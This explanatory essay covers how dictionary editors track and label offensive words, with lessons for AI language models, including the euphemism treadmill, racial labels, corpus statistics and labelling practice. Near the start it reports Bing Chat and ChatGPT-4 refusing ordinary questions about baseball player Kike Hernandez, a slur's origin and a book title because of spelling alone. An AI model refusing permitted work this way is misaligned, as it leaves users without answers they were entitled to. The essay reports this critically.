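# Keeping AI models' norms about offensive language current as usage changes

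## Offensive words, dictionary labels, and how offensiveness changes

Words can become offensive, and some later stop being offensive. An AI language model learns how people judge words from text that ends at a fixed date, its training cutoff, and its developer adds rules about which words the model should avoid, explain or decline to discuss. Both the learned judgements and the rules become outdated as usage changes. Dictionary editors have dealt with the same problem for much longer, because the label "offensive" records an editor's judgement, in a particular year, of how people took the word at the time. It is unclear how much of their practice model developers could borrow.

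Some failures involve a word that was never offensive in the sense the user meant. *Bing Chat and ChatGPT-4 Reject Queries That Mention Kike Hernandez*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the two chatbots, which ran on the same underlying software, refused to answer questions about the baseball player. His first name is an ordinary Spanish nickname for Enrique that is spelled like an English insult for Jews but sounds quite different. When a user typed the name with its accents, the chatbots answered normally, and a question about the origin of the accented word produced an explanation of the English insult. The systems therefore had the information, and the spelling seems to have triggered the refusals. They also refused questions about the origin of an anti-gay insult and about reviews of a book by the legal scholar Randall Kennedy that has a racial insult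 for its title.

Both chatbots are several generations old, but their refusals help illustrate the terms. A slur is a word that insults people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. Many words have several senses, or meanings, and the same spelling can be a slur in one sense and harmless in another. A usage label is a short tag, such as "offensive" or "dated", that describes how people use or receive a word. Dictionary editors therefore attach these labels to senses rather than spellings, whereas the chatbots' block on Hernandez worked like a label on a spelling.

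The question about origins and the book title raise the distinction between use and mention. Someone who calls a neighbour by a slur uses it, while someone who looks the slur up, quotes it from a court record or asks how old it is only mentions it. The blog's author argues that people who would bar others from even mentioning slurs aloud want to spare the listener, and that this reason doesn't apply when the listener is a computer program. That seems right about the question a user types, but it leaves open how the program should word its answer, which a person will read.

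### "Offensive" and "disparaging"

Dictionary.com's guide to its labels, *Disparaging, Offensive, Informal, Obsolete*, separates what the speaker intends from how the hearer reacts. A term is "Disparaging" if people use it to belittle or insult someone, even if the listener does not take it that way. A term is "Offensive" if the person who hears or reads it is likely to take it as an insult, whether or not the speaker meant one. "Derogatory", a common label elsewhere, means much the same as "disparaging". Dictionary.com's editors combine "Disparaging" and "Offensive" when a term is both, and they have a stronger label, "Extremely Disparaging and Offensive", for ethnic, racist and anti-LGBTQ+ slurs.

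The guide uses "Eskimo" as an example of a word that can be offensive without being disparaging. Many people who say it know nothing of its history and intend no insult, so "disparaging" would misdescribe their use of it. But many of the people it refers to consider it a racist term that colonisers forced on them, and Dictionary.com labels it "Sometimes Offensive". The qualifier "Sometimes" indicates that reactions differ, which a list of banned words cannot do because a word is either on the list or off it.

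A missing label is weak evidence that a word is harmless. Dictionary.com doesn't label "doofus" as "Disparaging" because the insult is plain from the definition. A developer who built a list of insults from labelled words would miss "doofus" and many words like it.

The distinction also affects whether some apparent model errors are really errors. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech* describes a study that generated 1.3 million sentences to compare the systems companies use to detect hate speech. A minority of the sentences were neutral or positive, and some of these praised a group while calling it by a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation model from the French company Mistral still treated the slur as harmful. They were wrong if the test is the speaker's intention, but their judgment is defensible if the test is a hearer's likely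 reaction, since a person can feel insulted by a slur even in a compliment. A rule that forbids "offensive or derogatory language" without specifying a test leaves that choice to the model.

None of these labels is a recommendation. Dictionary.com's help page *Why Are There Offensive Or Explicit Words In The Dictionary?* says that its editors record words as people use them, not as any person or group wishes people would, and that listing a word does not encourage anyone to say it. The age labels follow fairly mechanically from this principle. "Obsolete" means that a word has not been in wide use since at least 1750, "Archaic" that it was common until around 1900, and "Older Use" that it was common in the mid-1900s and is now used mostly by older people. The guide notes that "Older Use" will apply to different words as generations age. The "offensive" label has no such dates, so an editor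 has to notice when reactions have shifted, which happens in several ways.

### How a word's standing changes

Linguists call a word's movement towards a more negative meaning pejoration, and medical terms offer clear examples. Cambridge University Press' *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill* (2020) explains that doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as classes in a system for grading intelligence. "Idiot" dates from the fourteenth century and "imbecile" from the sixteenth; "moron" is much younger, and replaced "simpleton" and "feebleminded". Doctors no longer use "idiot", "imbecile" or "moron" as medical terms, but people still use them as insults. Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves* describes an American association concerned with intellectual disability that had "idiotic and feebleminded" in its name when people thought the words compassionate.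 The words became schoolyard taunts, and by 1933 the association had removed them. Two name changes later, in 2007, it became the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities.

The association's repeated renaming seems to fit a cycle that the psychologist Steven Pinker (1994) gave its current name in a newspaper op-ed, *The Euphemism Treadmill*. People invent a polite word for something distasteful or emotionally charged, the new word picks up the associations of the old one, and they need another. In the passage that the quotation site WIST (2021) reprints, "water closet" gives way to "toilet", then "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory", while "garbage collection" becomes "sanitation" and then "environmental services". Pinker argues that "concepts, not words, are in charge", so a new name takes on the associations of the thing it names without changing how people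 see that thing. The observation was not entirely new, since Wiktionary's entry for *euphemism treadmill* credits Sharon Henderson Taylor with the phrase "euphemism cycle" in 1974.

Pinker was objecting to what he saw as the mandated replacement of unobjectionable terms. The linguist John McWhorter accepts the mechanism but, in a passage quoted in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, calls it inevitable and healthy, because people can change their words faster than their opinions, and the opinions then catch up with the new word. The dispute hardly matters to someone maintaining a dictionary or a model, because on either account today's polite term is likely to need replacing, and nobody can say in advance when.

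The euphemism treadmill does not always make old terms offensive. "Water closet" is merely old-fashioned, and a model that treated every abandoned euphemism as an insult would misclassify terms like it. One of Pinker's chains of replacement terms runs from "slum" to "ghetto" to "inner city" and, at the Los Angeles Times, back to "slum".

A word can also gain an insulting sense and keep its harmless one. "Gammon" is cured ham, and in the late 2010s it became a British political insult, aimed mostly at red-faced older men with right-wing views. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) use the word to show how several changes can happen together, as its meaning moved from food to a person, its typical subject moved to politics, and its tone turned negative. They suspect that automatic hate-speech detectors miss the insult because they rely on the older association,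 which has more evidence in the training data. The opposite mistake would be to flag the word as an insult when it refers to food. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) find that words such as "snowflake" have also kept their harmless sense, and warn that models tend to treat words that are offensive now but weren't in the past as if they had always been offensive.

The changes described so far come from the habits of everyone who uses a word, but a group can also decide that it wants a different name. The best-measured case is the names for Black Americans. *Changing Racial Labels* (Tom W. Smith, 1992) traces the standard term from "Colored" in the nineteenth century to "Negro", then "Black" and perhaps "African American". Supporters promoted each new term as a mark of pride. Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois led the movement for "Negro", which had earlier been used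 as a put-down. By the 1930s it was the preferred term, and "Colored" sounded somewhat antiquated. Some thirty years later, activists attacked "Negro" as a name that whites had imposed and that suggested subservience. They promoted "Black", although that word also had negative associations. In 1963, Black and white college students alike had rated "black person" well below "Negro".

In May 1969, in the middle of this change, the polling company Gallup asked Black Americans which names they liked most and least (Gallup, *Black Americans' Preferred Racial Label*).

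| Name | Like most (%) | Like least (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negroes | 38 | 11 |
| Colored people | 20 | 32 |
| Blacks | 19 | 26 |
| Afro-Americans | 10 | 11 |

In this poll, more people disliked "Blacks" than liked it. An adviser who followed it would have confidently recommended "Negroes", and that advice would have been out of date almost immediately. Smith counted the wording of questions in national surveys, excluding those about "black power", and found that the share using "Black" rose from 2.6 percent in 1965–69 to 84.1 percent in 1970–74. These figures measure pollsters' habits rather than Black Americans' preferences, but pollsters depend on the goodwill of the people they interview, and Smith describes them as trying neither to lead popular usage nor to lag behind it. By 1974, a clear majority of Black respondents preferred "Black".

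Younger Black Americans were more likely to favour "Black" and to object to the older names. In a 1982 survey, 61 percent of Black respondents born after 1942 favoured "Black", compared with 55 percent of those born between 1933 and 1942 and 40 percent of those born earlier. In 1979–80, ten years after the public argument was over, 64 percent of the youngest group found "Negro" and "colored" unacceptable, but only 32.5 percent of the oldest did.

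In December 1988, a meeting of Black leaders in Chicago endorsed the next proposed name, "African American". Jesse Jackson, speaking for the group, called "black" baseless and argued that the new name would connect Black Americans to a heritage, as "Italian American" does. Use of the term in the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times rose four- or fivefold within months. It was then used alongside "Black" and never replaced it. In 2019, Gallup found that 64 percent of Black Americans said it did not matter to them which term people used, and the rest were almost evenly split.

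Those percentages depend on how the question is asked. Gallup notes that Smith had already found this effect in stated preferences, and later polls bear it out. A 2011 poll by NBC News and the Wall Street Journal did not offer "does not matter" as an answer, and 42 percent chose "Black", 35 percent chose "African American" and only 13 percent volunteered that it made no difference. Anyone quoting one of these polls as evidence that a term does or does not offend needs to know which question the pollster asked.

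Smith's history also tests the treadmill. Pinker listed the names of Black Americans among his examples, and suggested that we will know equality has arrived when names for minorities stop changing. Smith quotes Evan Kemp of the Disability Rights Center, who made a similar argument in 1989. Kemp said that the name of a demeaned group becomes demeaning itself, and that the names will change every generation or so until society accepts the group. Du Bois was more sceptical, and told a young correspondent in 1928 that a different name would not remove prejudice or shame. The record since 1988 doesn't fit any of these views very neatly. "Black" has been standard for half a century, and few would take that as proof of equality. Stigma seems to drive changes of name, but campaigns, generational change and habit also affect when they happen.

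Finally, the people a slur targets may reclaim it as a neutral or proud name for themselves, so that the same word can express pride or insult. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found that no moderation system they audited could reliably tell these uses apart.

### How fast the changes run

The old clinical terms took decades or centuries to become plain insults. The standing of "Black" changed much faster. Smith describes the change as hotly debated in 1967 and 1968 and largely complete by the early 1970s. Words caught up in the news may become more insulting within weeks, though few studies date changes that precisely. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of terms for Asian communities that grew more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic while what they referred to hardly changed. Words that people have come to avoid can also return to use. Some public figures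 and internet users have recently taken up "retarded" again, though many people still find it offensive.

The words people use to talk about offence also change, but more slowly. The psychologist Nick Haslam proposed in 2016 that concepts of harm had widened over the previous half-century to cover both milder cases and new kinds of case, and called this "concept creep". Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, tested the idea on five words: "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma". For each decade, they drew sentences containing each word from some 825,000 psychology abstracts and 250,000 general texts from 1970 to 2017, and measured how similar the surrounding words were. They took less similar contexts to mean a broader concept.

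Meanings generally broadened, but unevenly. "Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" have widened since the 1990s, while "trauma" and "prejudice" have stayed about as broad as they were. The effect was clearer in psychology journals than in ordinary prose. Five words are a small sample, and none of them is a slur, but the result still matters for AI models because developers write their rules in this vocabulary. Chance and Chang quote the definition of "harassment" that OpenAI's moderation model uses, which is content that promotes "harassing language towards any target". If the meaning of "harassing" widens, the rule widens too, even if nobody edits it.

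Whoever maintains norms about words, in a dictionary or in a model, can therefore err by keeping a norm after usage has moved or by changing it before usage has settled. The Pew Research Center noted that the 2010 United States census form still offered the category "black, African American, or Negro", some forty years after pollsters had dropped "Negro". The Census Bureau was not necessarily being careless, since many of the oldest respondents in 1979–80 had no objection to the word, but most of that generation had died by 2010. An editor would have made the second error by taking the Chicago announcement of 1988 as final and marking "Black" as dated or offensive. Prominent leaders, a rising count in the newspapers and the precedent of "Negro" would have supported the change, but most Black Americans were still content with "Black" thirty years later. Smith, writing three years after the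 announcement, left the question open.

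## The evidence dictionary editors collect

In early 1989, the main evidence on whether "Black" was falling out of use was a public announcement and a rising count from two newspapers. A dictionary editor would also have wanted examples of the word from many kinds of sources, counts from a much larger collection of text, and some record of how the people it names feel about it. Editors have well-developed methods for gathering examples and counts, but their evidence of people's reactions is less systematic.

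### Citation files and reading programmes

Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, has about 16 million citations, which are dated, sourced examples of words in use. Defector's *The Annotated History Of A Slur* describes them as three-by-five-inch slips of paper in metal cabinets that stretch around the editorial floor in Springfield, Massachusetts. Over more than a century, editors took them from newspapers, novels, radio transcripts, government reports, seed catalogues, cereal boxes and menus. In *The Dictionary, the Definer, and How the Internet Has Changed Them Both* (2021), senior editor Emily Brewster explains that editors highlight a word as they read and keep the passage around it, in case it helps someone write a definition. The company expects its editors to spend part of each working day on this.

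The file depends on what those readers notice, and people notice odd words more than ordinary ones. To counter this, Philip Gove, then editor-in-chief, told his staff in the 1950s to take several citations from a single passage. Even so, a citation file is good evidence that a use exists but poor evidence of how common it is. If a file has thirty hostile citations and ten neutral ones, readers may only have noticed the hostile uses more often.

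Brewster's work on "side-eye", a sidelong glance of scorn or suspicion, illustrates what citations can settle. The files held 29 examples, from a 1916 Arizona newspaper to magazines of 2016. They came from North America, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and included both quoted speech and ordinary prose. The word's meaning was clear in them, and most were recent. Searches of Nexis, a news database, showed use climbing from about 2010. That was enough for an entry, and Brewster did not need to know how people felt about the word.

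The *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), which traces words through their whole history, gathers quotations by having readers work systematically through chosen texts. According to Examining the OED's *OED3 quotation sources*, the original editors relied heavily on a few authors, notably Shakespeare, for English between 1500 and 1700. Readers for the third edition have added wills, inventories, account books, diaries, letters and women's writing. Jonathan Dent, an editor of new words, says the sources for current slang include hip-hop lyrics, sitcom scripts, Twitter and examples that the public sends in (VICE's *Why the Oxford English Dictionary Declared 'YOLO' and 'Clickbait' to Be Words*). Scripts are usable but second-hand evidence of how people insult each other.

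### Monitor corpora and frequency

To find out how common a use is, editors search a corpus, a large collection of texts. A monitor corpus keeps growing, so editors can compare one month or year with another. In the 1980s Jeremy Clear, in *Trawling the language*, imagined adding perhaps a million words a month and discarding most of the text after processing, since there would be no need to keep every example.

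Publishers now collect evidence on a far larger scale. In 2013 Katherine Connor Martin, who headed Oxford University Press's American dictionaries, described a monitor corpus that drew on more than 12,000 news feeds and grew by about 150 million words a month. The current Oxford Monitor Corpus contains web-based news from 2017 onwards, and Salazar and Wild (2022), in *The Oxford English Dictionary and the language of Covid-19*, put it at over 14 billion words. Oxford University Press's *Oxford Word of the Year 2025 press kit* (2025) gives a figure of 30 billion words for Oxford's corpus, with monthly updates from sources around the world, and its *Shortlist unveiled for Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) gives 32 billion. Other publishers can rent access to a larger corpus, Sketch Engine's *English Trends corpus*, which is made up largely of news articles. It passed 85 billion words in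 March 2025 and gains about 70 million a week.

Because corpora differ in size, editors convert raw counts into a rate:

frequency per million = (occurrences ÷ words in the corpus) × 1,000,000

Clear pointed out that many words familiar to most adults occur less than once per million words. A word with a frequency of 0.5 per million would appear three or four times in a corpus of 7 million words, too few to draw conclusions from, and about 16,000 times in a corpus of 32 billion. Many slurs are rare in news text, so corpus size matters a good deal for studying them.

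Editors also use counts to check their own impressions. In Cooperman's *Before You Get All Extra, Parse This* (2019), Brewster warns of the "recency fallacy", in which a person notices a word, sees it everywhere and decides that it must be new. Though OED editors have no fixed frequency that a word must reach, they check each month's keywords, the words much more frequent in that month than in the corpus as a whole, against existing entries. In June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, the top ten keywords included "racism", "anti-racism", "brutality" and "Confederate".

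A jump in a word's frequency is a reason to reread its entry, but it is weak evidence about offence. In Martin's list for 2013, "meteor" jumped in February, when one exploded over Russia, and "baby" rose in July with a royal birth. "Wet market", a Southeast Asian term for a market selling fresh food, rose in early 2020, when people elsewhere confused such places with illegal wildlife markets and attacked them. The term was attracting stigma while "meteor" was not, but an editor could not have distinguished the two cases using the counts alone.

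In *Fra ‘sandheden om sproget’ til et opgør med stereotyper* (roughly, "From 'the truth about language' to a reckoning with stereotypes"), Nimb (2024), an editor at the society that publishes the Danish Dictionary, looked for a more specific pattern. The idea was that a word would become much more frequent in newspapers while people argued about it, then drop below its old level as writers began to avoid it. In a corpus of about 1.3 billion words, the Danish words for "slaves" and "Eskimo", and an old word for Black people, tended to follow this pattern. But harmless words can follow it for other reasons, so Nimb concludes that it can only confirm a suspicion an editor already has.

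### Concordances and collocates

Editors next read the word's occurrences in a concordance, which lists them one to a line with some of the text on either side. An editor sorts the lines by the neighbouring word, groups them by sense, and notes whether the writer is using the word, quoting somebody else or discussing it. For "gammon", grouping by sense would separate references to ham from uses of the word as a political insult.

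Some lines fit none of a word's senses because they use the word as a name. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects changes of meaning in slang and standard words, has a separate category for the names of brands, companies and songs, because these made up a substantial part of the real examples. Excluding names can change the share of lines that are hostile. If 30 of 200 lines are hostile, that is 15 percent, but if 40 of the 200 are the title of a song, the hostile share of the remaining 160 is 19 percent.

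Collocates are words that appear beside the target more often than chance predicts. Editors find them by comparing the observed number of meetings, O, with the number expected by chance, E. One common measure, the mutual information score, is:

MI = log₂(O ÷ E), where E = (frequency of the target × frequency of the neighbour × span) ÷ corpus size

The span is the number of positions searched around the target, so four words on each side gives a span of eight. Suppose the target occurs 20,000 times in a billion words and "disgusting" occurs 10,000 times. By chance, they would occur together about 20,000 × 10,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1.6 times. If they occur together 80 times, the ratio is 50 and the score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, is about 5.6. The measure is known to overrate rare words. A misspelling that occurs once in the corpus, and happens to fall beside the target,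 scores about 12.6. Editors therefore ignore pairs below some minimum count.

Software can also group collocates by grammatical relation, so that an editor can see separately which adjectives describe a noun and which verbs act on it. Sketch Engine's *Oxford English Corpus* lists a tool that does this, the "word sketch", for Oxford's older corpus. Merriam-Webster's editors looked at modifiers when they revised the entry for "marriage". Kory Stamper, then an editor there, explains in Literary Hub that writers seldom put "gay", "same-sex" or "heterosexual" before the word until the 1990s. By 2003 "gay" and "same-sex" were its two most frequent modifiers. The editors took this as a sign that writers were still distinguishing two kinds of marriage, so they wrote a separate subsense rather than broadening the old one.

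Collocates can also show a change of tone. Salazar and Wild compared the words found near "frontline" in 2020 with those of earlier years and found many more mentions of nurses, medics, heroes and warriors. OED editors expanded the definition to mention workers whose service the community regards as vital. An editor checking for pejoration would make the same comparison but look for words of contempt instead of praise.

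### Has hostile use really increased?

Suppose an editor draws 200 lines at random from one year's text and judges 30 of them, or 15 percent, hostile, meaning that the writer uses the word to attack someone. Another 200 lines would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to account for this, puts the share in the whole year's text between about 11 and 21 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Some years later the editor repeats this and finds 50 hostile lines in 200, or 25 percent, with an interval of about 20 to 31 percent.

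The intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't settle whether the share has changed. The usual test compares the difference with its own sampling error. Across both samples, 80 lines in 400 are hostile, or 20 percent. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.04

The difference is 0.10, so z = 0.10 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about once in 80 attempts. For a single word the editor already had reason to check, this is fairly strong evidence that the corpus has changed. The evidence is weaker if software ran the same test on a thousand words, because about a dozen would pass by chance. The test also assumes that the lines are independent, which may not be true in web news, where many sites carry the same agency story.

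Even a sound result describes only the texts in the corpus, and the mix of texts may have changed while usage stayed the same. Suppose a corpus combines newspapers, where 10 percent of a word's uses are hostile, with internet forums, where 35 percent are. If the compilers add more forum texts, the overall share of hostile uses rises even though neither rate has changed.

| | First sample | Second sample |
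|---|---|---|
| Newspaper lines | 160 | 80 |
| Hostile newspaper lines | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Forum lines | 40 | 120 |
| Hostile forum lines | 14 (35%) | 42 (35%) |
| All hostile lines | 30 of 200 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The totals are the same as in the first calculation and z is still 2.5, but nobody has started using the word differently. To guard against this, an editor can compare newspapers with newspapers and forums with forums, or weight both years to the same mix. With equal weights, both years in the table come out at 22.5 percent. The compilers can also keep the mix steady from the start. In *The Corpus of Contemporary American English as the first reliable monitor corpus*, Davies presents this as the main advantage of his corpus, which he divided evenly between spoken English, fiction, magazines, newspapers and academic writing. Comparing like with like leaves smaller samples.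 Forty forum lines with 14 hostile ones give an interval of roughly 22 to 50 percent, so the editor would have to read several hundred more.

The count can also change if a different editor sorts the lines. A second editor might agree about all 30 hostile lines in the first sample but also mark one harmless line in ten as hostile, perhaps because it is ironic. That editor would count 47 hostile lines in the same text, a difference nearly as large as the whole apparent increase. Disagreement on this scale is plausible. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three lexicographers who assigned senses to words in context reached a kappa of 0.537, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They were choosing among very fine distinctions in examples that software had picked out as contested, so editors would probably agree more often on ordinary lines. Still, one person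 should sort both samples, preferably without seeing the dates.

### Why counting is not enough

If an editor has done all this properly and hostile use has risen, the rise is much stronger evidence for the label "derogatory" than for "offensive", because texts rarely include the hearer's reaction.

Corpus evidence supports regional labels more directly than labels for offensiveness. Salazar and Wild report that OED editors marked "frontliner" as "now chiefly South-East Asian" because the word was far more frequent in the Philippines and Malaysia than elsewhere. The editors could take that label almost directly from the counts because the corpus records where each text comes from, but no corpus records how each reader felt. One of Oxford's editors, discussing the entry for a common sexist insult with The Bookseller, said that it was hard "to balance the facts and the reception".

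A hostile line may also express hostility to a group and have little to do with the word. A newspaper that runs angry stories about immigrants will put angry words beside "immigrants", and a count of such lines would make an ordinary noun look like an insult. The Danish Dictionary's editors met a milder form of this problem. They built a corpus of 40 million words from 1983 to 1992 and balanced it with great care. It included diaries and speech, and women were a third of the writers. Nimb recounts that the typical word pairs still included "his office" and "his ideas", and "her hair" and "her laughter". Texts by women alone gave equally stereotyped results. Editors can check for this problem by also sorting lines for a neutral synonym. If hostile lines have become more common at the same rate for both words, attitudes to the group have probably changed and the word has not.

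Merriam-Webster's editors collect examples from Twitter and Reddit, but Brewster says they aim to define words as they appear "especially in published, edited text", because regular use there suggests that a word will last. That rule is sensible for deciding what to define but poor for judging offence, because the people a slur names may have had little say in what got published. According to Defector, "redskin" looked harmless to editors for decades because the white writers they read used it casually.

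Speech and in-group use are even less well represented. Oxford University Press acknowledges that its corpus does not cover some kinds of language well and that its editors often spot developments there themselves. A group may use a reclaimed slur among friends every day, while the news corpus contains mainly outsiders' quotations of it. Language models now write some of the text on the web, which further complicates the mix of evidence.

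How often a word is used also doesn't show whether it is offensive. According to a Defector article, "redskin" was the most widely used racial slur in print during the years when a Washington football team had the name. "Papabile", which means "likely to be elected pope", is rarely used except around a papal conclave, and it offends nobody.

### Evidence of how people react

Editors collect several kinds of evidence. Merriam-Webster's file on "redskin" contains most of them: a novelist's remark that a character's use of the word was disrespectful, a rival dictionary's label from 1973, and letters from Native American readers.

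The novelist's remark is a comment on the word itself, the one kind of reaction that an editor can look for in a corpus. The editor searches for the word near "slur", "offensive", "outdated" or "prefer to be called", or for writers who apologise before using it, rather than counting hostile lines. These comments may be few, but ten of them can be more useful than 200 ordinary lines because they show that somebody objects, though not how many people agree.

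Emails from readers are more direct evidence, but harder to weigh. The Danish Dictionary received more than 12,000 in a decade, according to Jensen, Lorentzen and Svendsen, in *Hvordan får ordbogen mest muligt ud af brugerhenvendelser?* ("How can the dictionary get the most out of user enquiries?"). In 2019, many readers asked how the entry for "skin-coloured" could define it as peach or northern European when many people in Denmark do not have pale skin. Two others complained at almost the same time about the label "mostly derogatory" on the old Danish word for Black people. One said that the word was always derogatory and that only very uninformed people thought otherwise. The other had never heard anyone use it to belittle and considered it an ordinary, objective word. Nimb notes that the label satisfied neither of them. The editors suspected that age might explain the difference, but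 could not check this in the corpus.

A large number of letters may represent one opinion. In March 2009 Stamper found hundreds of emails about "marriage" in her inbox, six years after the new subsense had appeared almost without complaint. A conservative news site had just run a story about the subsense, and a white-nationalist blogger had told his readers to write in. Stamper's first step is to find out where such messages are coming from, because five hundred letters prompted by one article are weaker evidence than twenty written independently.

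A complaint can also prompt editors to re-examine the evidence. After objections in Brazil, Oxford Languages, the dictionary division of Oxford University Press, reviewed its Portuguese definitions of "patroa" (a female boss) and "mulher-solteira" (literally "single woman"). It found the first out of date and rewrote it. The second was still accurate for certain regions, but the editors stopped displaying it because its presentation was misleading. For languages other than English, according to the division's *Sensitivity Labelling* page, lexicographers review sensitive entries with native speakers, who can describe reactions that an outsider would miss in print.

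Editors can quickly check how other dictionaries label a word. Nimb noticed that the Danish Dictionary had no label on an old name for the Sami people, while a Swedish dictionary marked the equivalent as strongly derogatory and old-fashioned. But agreement between dictionaries may only mean that one editor has followed another, and dictionaries often disagree. Defector cites a 2002 study in which the linguist Robert Wachal compared 26 ethnic slurs in 25 dictionaries. Labels for "redskin" ranged from none to "taboo and dated". Pettini (2024), in *View and Hide Definitions of Racist Hate Speech*, looked up 285 English ethnic slurs in Google's English dictionary. Most were there, but the dictionary treated fewer than half of the 285 as slurs.

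Style guides show which words an organisation has decided to avoid, and Nimb mentions that the BBC reissues its guidelines every four or five years. Style guides also affect the other evidence editors collect. Once newspapers adopt a rule against a word, they print it mostly in quotations and in articles about the rule, so an editor who reads only newspapers may conclude that people have stopped saying it.

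Surveys come closest to measuring reactions, though the polls on names for Black Americans showed how much the answers depend on the question. Nimb proposes a small, repeatable survey for dictionaries. Linguists of different ages and both sexes would rate each sensitive word quickly and by intuition, following a scheme by two other lexicographers, Gerhard van Huyssteen and Carole Tiberius. They would rate how taboo the word is, how often people mean its controversial sense, whether it serves as a term of abuse, how deliberate the speaker's insult is, and whether a hearer would find it strongly offensive, slightly offensive, politically incorrect or none of these. The scheme therefore separates the speaker's intention from the effect on the hearer. Nimb would also keep the disagreements between raters, whereas lexicographers have usually negotiated until they had a single answer.

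This improves on one editor's instinct, but the raters would still be linguists, and varying their age and sex doesn't ensure that any of them belongs to the group a word names. Nimb cites the polling company Ipsos MORI as a model, whose 2021 focus groups on offensive language in broadcasting also varied in ethnicity. How to count the answers depends on whose offence should matter, and no sampling method can decide that. Nimb concedes that the ratings would also become outdated quickly.

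### Labels assigned by software

All this work makes automation attractive, and it already helps editors find candidate words. Nimb's team started from the words the Danish Dictionary labels derogatory, about 1.5 percent of its entries, and used a linked thesaurus to collect their near-synonyms. By 2024 the list had reached about 1,200 words and expressions. It exposed inconsistencies in labelling. For example, of two equally rude words for a fat person, one was labelled "derogatory" and the other only "informal". Arhar Holdt et al. (2022), in *Extremely Offensive and Vulgar Vocabulary in the Responsive Thesaurus of Modern Slovene*, describe a similar effort for a thesaurus that relies heavily on automatic methods. They added labels and warning icons with longer explanations, and planned for users to help with the labelling.

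Having a language model make the judgement is harder. Franzese and colleagues gave models a word's Wiktionary definitions but not the word itself, so that the models could not rely on associations with it. The models had to answer "True" if the word had at least one offensive meaning and at least one that was not, and "False" otherwise. The team chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, for its speed and its high accuracy in a pilot on ten words. With only ten words, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 72 percent, by the same Wilson calculation as before.

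When the model failed, it had either reacted too strongly to offensive quotations or given too much weight to neutral ones that outnumbered them. It was treating the balance of quotations as evidence about the word, although that balance partly reflects which examples Wiktionary's volunteers chose. Gove tried to correct the same weakness in his staff's slips. The task was also easier than an editor's, because the definitions already contained a judgement about which senses were offensive, and the model only had to answer yes or no, without qualifiers such as "sometimes".

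Such a system is hard to check because the reference answers can be wrong. The lexicographers in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reviewed contested items in a standard test set for assigning word senses and changed 211 of its labels. Judgments of offensiveness are even less likely to have a single correct answer, so a developer who reports a model's accuracy at labeling offensive language also needs to say who supplied the reference answers and when.

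## How editors add, change and remove a label

Editors condense citations, counts and complaints into an italic label of one or two words. When something prompts an editor to reopen an entry, the editor picks a label, decides whether to soften it with a word such as "often", and attaches it to a sense or writes a note instead. The publisher then releases the result. Merriam-Webster, Dictionary.com and Oxford all work in roughly this way. Oxford has two separate sets of entries, one in its dictionaries of current English and one in the historical OED, which newspapers and petitioners often confuse.

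### What prompts a change

Traditionally, editors reconsidered a label when their publisher wanted a new edition. The OED still works partly like this. Its editors have been revising the whole dictionary since 1993 and publish the results online every quarter (Bailey 2022, *"Terf", "pangender" and "vaxxer" included in the OED new words list*), but an entry can wait decades to be revised. Nissinen (2015) compared 20 dictionaries in a master's thesis, *Insulting Nationality Words in Some British and American Dictionaries*, and found no warning in the OED's older entries for four slang words for Germans, including "Fritz" and "Jerry". The editors revised all four entries while the thesis was in progress, and added warnings. A missing label in the OED may therefore mean only that nobody has revised the entry since the second edition of 1989.

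Oxford's editors of current English also review words by theme. Oxford Languages lists projects on mental health and intellectual disability, on politics, on sex and gender, and on race and ethnicity. For politics, the editors also watch the corpus for terms that are becoming sensitive. Judging related words together should help the editors catch inconsistencies like those Nimb found in the Danish Dictionary.

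Complaints come in through a contact form and social media. Companies that license Oxford's data also regularly pass on complaints from their own users. A news event can speed up a decision too. In October 2020, Merriam-Webster revised its entry for "sexual preference" while a Supreme Court nominee's use of the phrase was in the news.

### Choosing the label

Merriam-Webster's *Usage Labels* gives "disparaging", "offensive", "obscene" and "vulgar" the same definition. They mark words that people commonly use to hurt or shock, or that are likely to give offence even without that intention. A reader who finds "offensive" at an entry can't tell from this key whether speakers usually mean harm. Dictionary.com and its main source, the Random House Unabridged Dictionary, define "disparaging" and "offensive" separately. The Oxford Dictionary of English, which covers current usage, also separates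 them, but uses "derogatory" instead of "disparaging" and adds that "offensive" applies particularly to racial offence. The OED spells out its abbreviations but doesn't define them.

The same label can therefore mean different things in different dictionaries. Twelve of the 20 dictionaries Nissinen compared used the label "offensive". The American Heritage College Dictionary reserves it for slurs and similar words that also discredit the person who says them, while the Cambridge learner's dictionary applies it to anything very rude and likely to offend. Editors also judge the same word differently. Merriam-Webster marks "gringo" as "often disparaging", while Oxford's online dictionary labeled it "derogatory" and "humorous". A list that merges labels from several dictionaries mixes these definitions.

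None of the four dictionaries publishes a numerical threshold for labeling a word, such as a share of hostile citations or a number of complaints. Their guidance for readers also doesn't cover how many editors must agree, how they settle disagreements or who makes the final decision. The dictionaries seem unlikely to have an unpublished formula, since Merriam-Webster admits that no satisfactory objective test exists for "slang" and offers none for "offensive". The lexicographer Sidney Landau, whom Nissinen cites, wrote that the profession has no agreed criteria for calling a usage offensive, and that editors inevitably draw on their own experience and moral views.

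### Qualifiers, senses and notes

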